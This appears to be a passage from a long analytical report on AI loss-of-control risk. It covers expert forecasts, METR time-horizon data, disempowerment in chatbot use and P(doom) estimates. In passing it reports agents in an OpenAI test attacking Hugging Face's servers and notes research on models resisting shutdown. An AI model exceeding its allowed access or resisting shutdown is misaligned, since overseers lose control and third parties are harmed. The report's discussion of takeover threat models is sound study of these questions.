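The largest body of direct evidence concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

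Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and advise when to send them, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who submitted ratings might explain it. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so developers who train models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

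Two of the study's authors work at Anthropic and two others helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they have a stake in the question. The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the person did next. It also can't show whether governments or companies are losing control, because a person who lets Claude write every love letter might still vote, strike and change jobs.

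For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override AI recommendations. A low override rate would be hard to interpret, because staff who approve 99 out of 100 recommendations may be inattentive, or the recommendations may be good. An employer could find out which by including some recommendations it knew were wrong and counting how many the staff caught.

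Delegation alone is a weak sign of lost control. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane, and voters leave most laws to a parliament. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and take authority back. By their definition, people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it.

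In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who know how to make them. A benefits office could test this by processing a week's claims without AI. If it could not, its staff would have little real control over the system, even if one of them still signed every decision.

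## Is the danger distant?

Many AI researchers used to think it was too early to worry about losing control to machines, because machines capable of taking control were decades or even centuries away. Some researchers now expect such machines within a few years, while others don't expect them until the middle of the century. Those who thought the danger was distant mostly pointed to things machines couldn't do at the time, so we can check their reasons against what machines can do now.

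### What AI researchers used to say

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading computer scientists to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Panel members suggested that scientists explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely.

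The AAAI chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. But Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists were dealing with sudden progress and had recently paused some of their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's pace disappointing.

The panel still recommended research. Its members wanted better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could show how likely one was. In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency". The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel found them alarmist. About five years later, Selman saw many AI researchers change their minds, mainly because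 machines were finally beginning to see and hear well.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not share the new concern. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports that he thought evil AI might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively so far ahead. The next year he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one, according to Fortune (2016). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists him as a member of an earlier one.

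Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied to Ng in 2019 that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He thought Ng's comparison with Mars was false, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were spending heavily on making machines more capable. He compared AI research instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without working out what people would breathe.

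Russell is right that a distant problem can need early work. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like. For instance, researchers could not test whether models resist shutdown until models could understand a warning and edit a file. Ng's doubt that early work would be productive was therefore more reasonable than his guess of hundreds of years.

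The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, hosted by Stanford University, plans to review AI every five years for at least a century. Its first review, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The 17 experts who wrote it said that nobody had developed machines with lasting long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so soon, and that "superhuman robots" were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. They recommended research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society. Five of the 17 had been on the AAAI panel, so the two reviews were not independent.

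Russell rightly complained that the Stanford experts gave no argument or evidence for their remark about superhuman robots. He may have been unfair to read it as a claim that human-level AI is impossible, because the experts were contrasting reality with films. Their statement that there was no imminent threat was much easier to defend, and nothing that has happened since suggests that AI was about to take over in 2016.

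### How the old reasons have aged

The Stanford experts saw no "general purpose" AI in 2016. Each application needed years of specialised research, and a program that recognised faces couldn't translate a letter. Today a single language model can translate the letter, write a program and explain a medical test without being built separately for each task. BetaKit reports that in October 2026 Christiano reminded reporters that AI couldn't put a sentence together a decade earlier. The lack of general ability is now a poor reason to think the danger is distant, even though AI systems are still much better at some kinds of work than at others.

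Ng's main technical reason was that machines learned badly from few examples. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Machines still learn inefficiently. A child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens, while language models are trained on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. The models still translate well because developers found more text and built bigger networks. So Ng was right that machines learn inefficiently, but he overestimated how much this would limit them, at least in language. It may matter more in work that offers few examples to learn from, such as staging a coup, even though plenty has been written about coups.

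AI has had more trouble with the physical world. The Stanford experts predicted that the limits and cost of reliable mechanical devices would restrict robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future, and robots' clumsy hands suggest that they were right. But they were too optimistic about cars, expecting self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon and thinking that traffic jams might be obsolete by 2030. They also underestimated progress in language, so their mistakes don't show that experts always expect too much or always expect too little.

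### How long a task can AI complete?

The remaining reason was that machines couldn't pursue a goal over a long period. The most widely quoted evidence on this comes from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours itself.

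Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimate of how often horizons had doubled since 2023 from every 165 days to every 131. Much of this change came from a new set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, making the trend steeper.

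The results look very different at a higher rate of success. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A curve of the usual shape through these two points is roughly

odds of success = (12 hours ÷ length of task)^0.6

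where the odds are the number of successes for each failure. A 12-hour task has odds of 1 to 1, and a 70-minute task has odds of about 4 to 1. A success rate of 95 per cent needs odds of 19 to 1, which the curve reaches for tasks of about five minutes. METR did not measure that figure, and the curve may be wrong so far from the middle, but it shows how misleading it would be to say simply that the model can do 12 hours of work.

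In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software, not general intelligence. The low bar matters less for breaking into computers, where an intruder can keep trying, than for a coup, where plotters who fail seldom get a second attempt.

The measurements are also "extremely noisy", in the words of David Rein of METR. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 15 months.

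The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which better statistics would not fix. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because models could do only 4-minute tasks in 2023 and can now do some 12-hour ones, which is clearly an improvement. But he is right that we can't use the graph to predict when AI will replace workers.

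In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real research work was much messier and that AI could complete only much shorter pieces of it. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable details. His finding doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, since that estimate covers well-specified tasks.

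The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also describes a more open-ended test by METR. Volunteers have spent two years competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

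The argument that machines can't plan is therefore much less reassuring than it was in 2016. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued one aim for days, despite many failures. But the aim came from a test OpenAI had given them, so they still lacked the lasting goals of their own that the Stanford experts had in mind.

### AI as a normal technology

The strongest current argument that the danger is distant is in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Their argument doesn't depend on machines being stupid. They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades and people to remain in control of it.

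They separate four things that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Diffusion can lag far behind invention because it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the lag is longest where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 ways organisations use software to predict what a person will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of this software still uses simple statistical methods that are decades old. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the company Epic, to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests partly because its inputs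 included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of the cases.

People used generative AI less than the headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

That figure is now more than two years old, and we can't tell from it alone whether diffusion will take decades. Starting from 2 per cent, near the middle of the range, AI use would have to double between four and five times to reach half of all working hours. This would take 20 years if use doubled about every four years, but less than five if it doubled every year.

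Firms do seem cautious. After the result for Claude Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, 2026) argued that such a record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor still held their view in the summer of 2026, when they published essays arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and can't yet do open-ended AI research.

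However, AI may be able to speed up its own adoption. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, notes that a company that buys computers also needs technicians, security experts and staff training. A sufficiently capable AI system could do all that work itself, starting the day after the company signed the contract. Alexander still considers regulation a very strong reason to expect delay. For example, a hospital might have to wait years for permission to use an AI system that could run its wards tomorrow.

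A takeover might not have to wait for AI to be widely adopted either. Agents that Hugging Face had never adopted still used its servers. The companies that build AI also start using it almost at once, often before they release it. Christiano's account of a takeover begins inside one of these companies, so it doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals change their software.

The slow spread of AI is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will soon depend on it so much that they gradually lose control of their institutions. It gives less protection against a system that takes what it needs, though even that system could control little in a hospital that still worked on paper.

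Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of that worry because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They present their scenario as the median outcome, so faster ones remain possible, and they say they don't know what would follow it.

### When do people expect human-level AI?

Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often predicting different events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its expert panel in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Christiano (2026) gave his forecasts in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

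| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
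| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones | Median of mid-2028 |
| Christiano | AI can do all AI research without people | Several months to several years |

Kokotajlo could be right about 2028 and the experts about 2050, because an AI company might be able to do without human programmers long before a machine could outdo the best lawyers, teachers and managers. Programming suits machines unusually well because a computer can check much of the work.

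The two AI Impacts dates are harder to reconcile. A machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation, and the survey asked what would be possible, not what firms would adopt. Yet the answers are 69 years apart. Perhaps the word "occupation" made researchers think of a machine replacing a whole person. Whatever the reason, a date that changes by 69 years when the question is worded slightly differently can't be very reliable.

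Researchers' forecasts also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, their date for machines being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. At the time of the 2023 survey, GPT-4 could do only those METR tasks that take people up to about 4 minutes, so many of the researchers might give an earlier date now.

Old data can't be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered in 2026 and still gave a median of 2050. That date assumes human-level AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Someone with exactly these answers would give human-level AI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The institute has said, however, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

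The forecasters closest to AI companies give earlier dates, partly because they rely more on measured trends. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new set of tasks. If Naam and Witkin are right that these tasks are a poor guide to real work, forecasts based on them may be too early.

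Experts disagree most about what will happen once AI does more of the research. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, AI companies could make more progress in algorithms than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Progress would have to be about 18 times as fast as the average over those years, far beyond the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, so his scenario depends on a great deal of acceleration that nobody has yet measured. An expert who expects AI's contribution to its own development to remain weak has little reason to name a date before the 2040s.

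Christiano calls his forecast extremely uncertain. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a meaningful risk of a takeover within six to 12 months, but that much of the risk was further out (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Mowshowitz reports that METR's findings on Anthropic in November led many people to expect faster progress. All the forecasts in the table predate those findings.

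The date also depends on what people decide to do. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario from Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, but it shows why two people with the same view of the technology could name very different years if only one of them expects governments to intervene.

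The reasons that have held up best are that robots are clumsy, AI is unreliable on long tasks, and most organisations are slow to change. They make it unlikely that machines will do nearly all human work within a few years. But people could lose control of a system well before it can do every job, and the obstacles to losing control have weakened the most. An AI system that was good at programming and research could be very hard to control even if it was poor at all manual work. Whether such a system arrives soon depends heavily on how quickly AI learns to do original research without people. METR's competition in the summer of 2026 suggests that AI had only just begun to do so.

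## How likely do experts think it is, and what are their numbers worth?

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently take control from it, range from 0 to 100 per cent. People call such an estimate a P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates often describe different events, and nobody has found a good way to check them. They are still good evidence that many people who know the technology well don't consider the danger negligible.

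### The main estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023, which asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

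AI Impacts asked a separate, randomly chosen group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent. It should have been lower than the median for the broader question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Perhaps people think an outcome is more likely when they are given a specific cause.

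About 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, are much less worried than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with experts on various threats to humanity. After months of argument, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

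The same institute asked its current expert panel how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

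The economist Tim Harford wrote in September 2026 about the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. These systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, tweeted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate.

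| Who | When | Event | By what date | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5% |
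| A separate group of AI researchers | 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | No date | None | Median 10% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow progress until 2030 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress until 2030 | Median 10% |
| AI forecasters | September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | None | Under 5% |
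| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | "Doom" | Unclear | None | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | None | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years | None | 15% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | None | About 10% |
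| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | No date | Developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

### Different disasters and different dates

One person could give several of these numbers without contradicting herself, and a newspaper could call any of them her P(doom). Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover this century, and that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone. Her figure for extinction through a takeover is then 5 per cent. If she also sees a 10 per cent chance that people gradually lose their influence without a takeover, her figure for severe disempowerment could be close to 30 per cent.

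The 2022 tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. A world in which machines ruled eight billion people would not count, but it would count in the AI Impacts survey and would meet Christiano's definition of a takeover. Different definitions, rather than different views of how dangerous AI is, may therefore explain part of the gap between the tournament's estimates and the others.

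Some estimates also include misuse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), combined the danger from the model itself with the danger from people, organisations and states, so a reader can't tell how much of it concerns machines out of control.

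The period an estimate covers matters as much as the definition of the event. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1 per cent a year. Christiano's 4 per cent is lower but covers only one year, so it implies a much more immediate danger, although of a different event. The period for Hinton's 10 per cent is uncertain. Harford mentions none, while Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026) gives it the same decade as Hubinger's.

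### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show how he reached his number. In a 2021 report he split the danger from power-seeking AI into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. The table gives the steps, as Thorstad restates them, and shows what happens if the first five probabilities are all ten percentage points lower or higher.

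| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
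| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Few people could explain why a step should get 40 per cent rather than 30 or 50, yet changes of that size across the steps can put the result anywhere from under 2 per cent to 12 per cent. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Someone who now considers the first two steps nearly settled, at 95 per cent each, would get about 9 per cent without changing their view of how such systems would behave.

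Critics who think the risk is higher object that splitting a claim into many steps tends to make it look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. Success at one stage made success at the next more likely, as with Steckler's list of obstacles to a takeover. People find it hard to allow for this in advance, because they have to imagine that things they doubt have already happened.

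People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so they may give a step a 90 per cent chance when it deserves 99. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. The same habit can make safety look unlikely. If a good outcome requires developers to align their most powerful systems, protect them from thieves and persuade rivals to be equally careful, and someone gives each of these an 80 per cent chance, the chance of a good outcome is about 51 per cent. That leaves a 49 per cent chance of a bad one.

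A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's leaves out gradual disempowerment by systems that never seek power, so his 5 per cent estimate does not cover every way AI could lead to disaster.

Thorstad makes the opposite objection, that the steps already assume too much. The third and fourth depend on the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power, and he argues that nobody has shown they would do so to a catastrophic degree. He gives no number of his own, but a reader persuaded by him might put the fourth step at 5 per cent instead of 65, which would lower the product to 0.4 per cent. Thorstad notes that others reject different steps. Some doubt that anyone can build such powerful systems by 2070, and a few philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

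Both objections are fair, and they don't cancel out. The calculation can't show who is right, but it can help two people find where they disagree. Someone whose estimate is 0.4 per cent and someone whose estimate is 12 per cent can go through the table and discover that they differ mainly about the fourth step, which is more productive to argue about than the total.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, took the uncertainty about each step into account and reached a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and thought it more likely than not that the risk is below 3 per cent. Suppose, for example, you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 20 per cent. The average is 7 per cent, though the risk is probably 1 per cent or less. Bates is right that the average hides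 this, but you would still need the average to insure against the disaster, because most of the danger comes from the 20 per cent possibility.

### Why Christiano's numbers rose

In a footnote to his statement of 9 September 2026, Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He added that he had no model behind these numbers and was using them to express his beliefs and the rough size of the problem. On 16 November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

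Headlines reported this as a forecast of about 10 per cent, but the wording was looser than that. In terms of multiples, the halfway point between 1 and 10 per cent is about 3.2 per cent, since 10 is roughly 3.2 times 3.2. On that scale, September's 4 per cent was already more like 10 than 1. Christiano did say that the previous two months had changed his view of how fast AI could advance, so his estimate very probably rose, but nobody can say exactly how much.

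Christiano's figure of nearly 50 per cent assumes that people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He told his Toronto audience that the chance of a takeover would then be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to take the fastest route. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes another figure from him, "maybe 20 percent" within a year, which covers anyone who can't go about life normally because of misaligned AI, including people caught up in the collateral damage.

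Two pieces of evidence influenced his view. One was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The other was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

Both concern speed. Neither is evidence that AI systems are more inclined to seek control than Christiano had thought, and he already knew about the attack on Hugging Face in September. By November he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. If we assume it would lead to a takeover 30 per cent of the time, the risk for the year is 10 per cent. Under the same assumption, a 4 per cent risk would correspond to a 13 per cent chance of superintelligence. So a change of mind about timing alone could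 account for the whole increase, although Christiano didn't publish such a calculation.

METR's report probably should not have changed anyone's view much. Mowshowitz says it was what one would have expected, because it agreed with the benchmark trends and with what employees of AI companies had been saying. The mathematical results are stronger evidence because other people can check a proof, but AI research is messier.

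### The case against putting a number on it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, think people mistake such figures for measurements when they are guesses. They first made the argument in 2024, in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued it in October 2026 with a new introduction, in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous.

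An insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No such class exists for AI takeovers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the people AI has killed so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

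A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can calculate the chance of a large one. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI companies, governments and machines will behave. Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities correctly, but he had to use his own judgment to estimate them.

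The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can't help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two would differ on only about one question in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

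This is a strong argument against trusting anyone who claims to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk. It works less well against estimates such as Hubinger's. If someone gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 50 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to doubt her estimates, because that would happen only about one time in 200 if they were right. But it is hard to find 50 events that resemble an AI takeover closely enough for this test.

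The best available test of forecasters may be how well they predict smaller disasters, because those forecasts can eventually be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. Harford sees the same advantage in the forecasts made by AI, which cover disasters that kill as few as a thousand people. But a forecaster who is right about accidents in power grids might still be wrong about superintelligence.

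Progress in AI provides another partial test, and the superforecasters, who were the less worried group, did worse on it. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if anyone does, because they have trained themselves to weigh many kinds of information. This result weakens that argument for questions that depend on how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction.

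Debate doesn't seem to bring the estimates closer together. The tournament changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Estimates more than 100 times apart can't both be accurate, and their average would be a figure that neither group believes.

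### Can anyone avoid giving a number?

A minister who lets a company release a powerful new AI system has judged the risk small enough to accept, whether or not she writes down a figure. If she would have stopped the release at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, she thinks the risk is lower than that. Stating a number makes her judgment easier to challenge. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that forecasts with probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. She also argued that they can complement other tools such as scenarios.

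Narayanan and Kapoor themselves come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which puts their upper limit for optimism at about 0.015 per cent. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay objected that people who can't estimate a danger can't be confident about what would make it worse.

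The reader is right about that claim, but their case doesn't depend on it. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification, and that writing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it one. They don't object to private hunches or to forecasting in general. The minister's decision implies only that she thinks the risk is below some level, not that she could defend 4 per cent against 2 or 8.

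Another reader pointed out that a P(doom) is hard to define, because it depends on what people do about the danger. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because getting it to do what its developers want is part of building a product that sells. Christiano, for example, gives 50 per cent if AI is developed as fast as possible, and lower figures when he allows for the precautions he expects. Someone who expected a strong warning to frighten governments into acting could think AI extremely dangerous and still give a low number.

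### Who answers, and who asks

About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance below 10 per cent, the share among all the researchers contacted would be only about 6 to 8 per cent. That is very unlikely, because people ignore surveys for many reasons, but the answers alone can't rule it out. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it.

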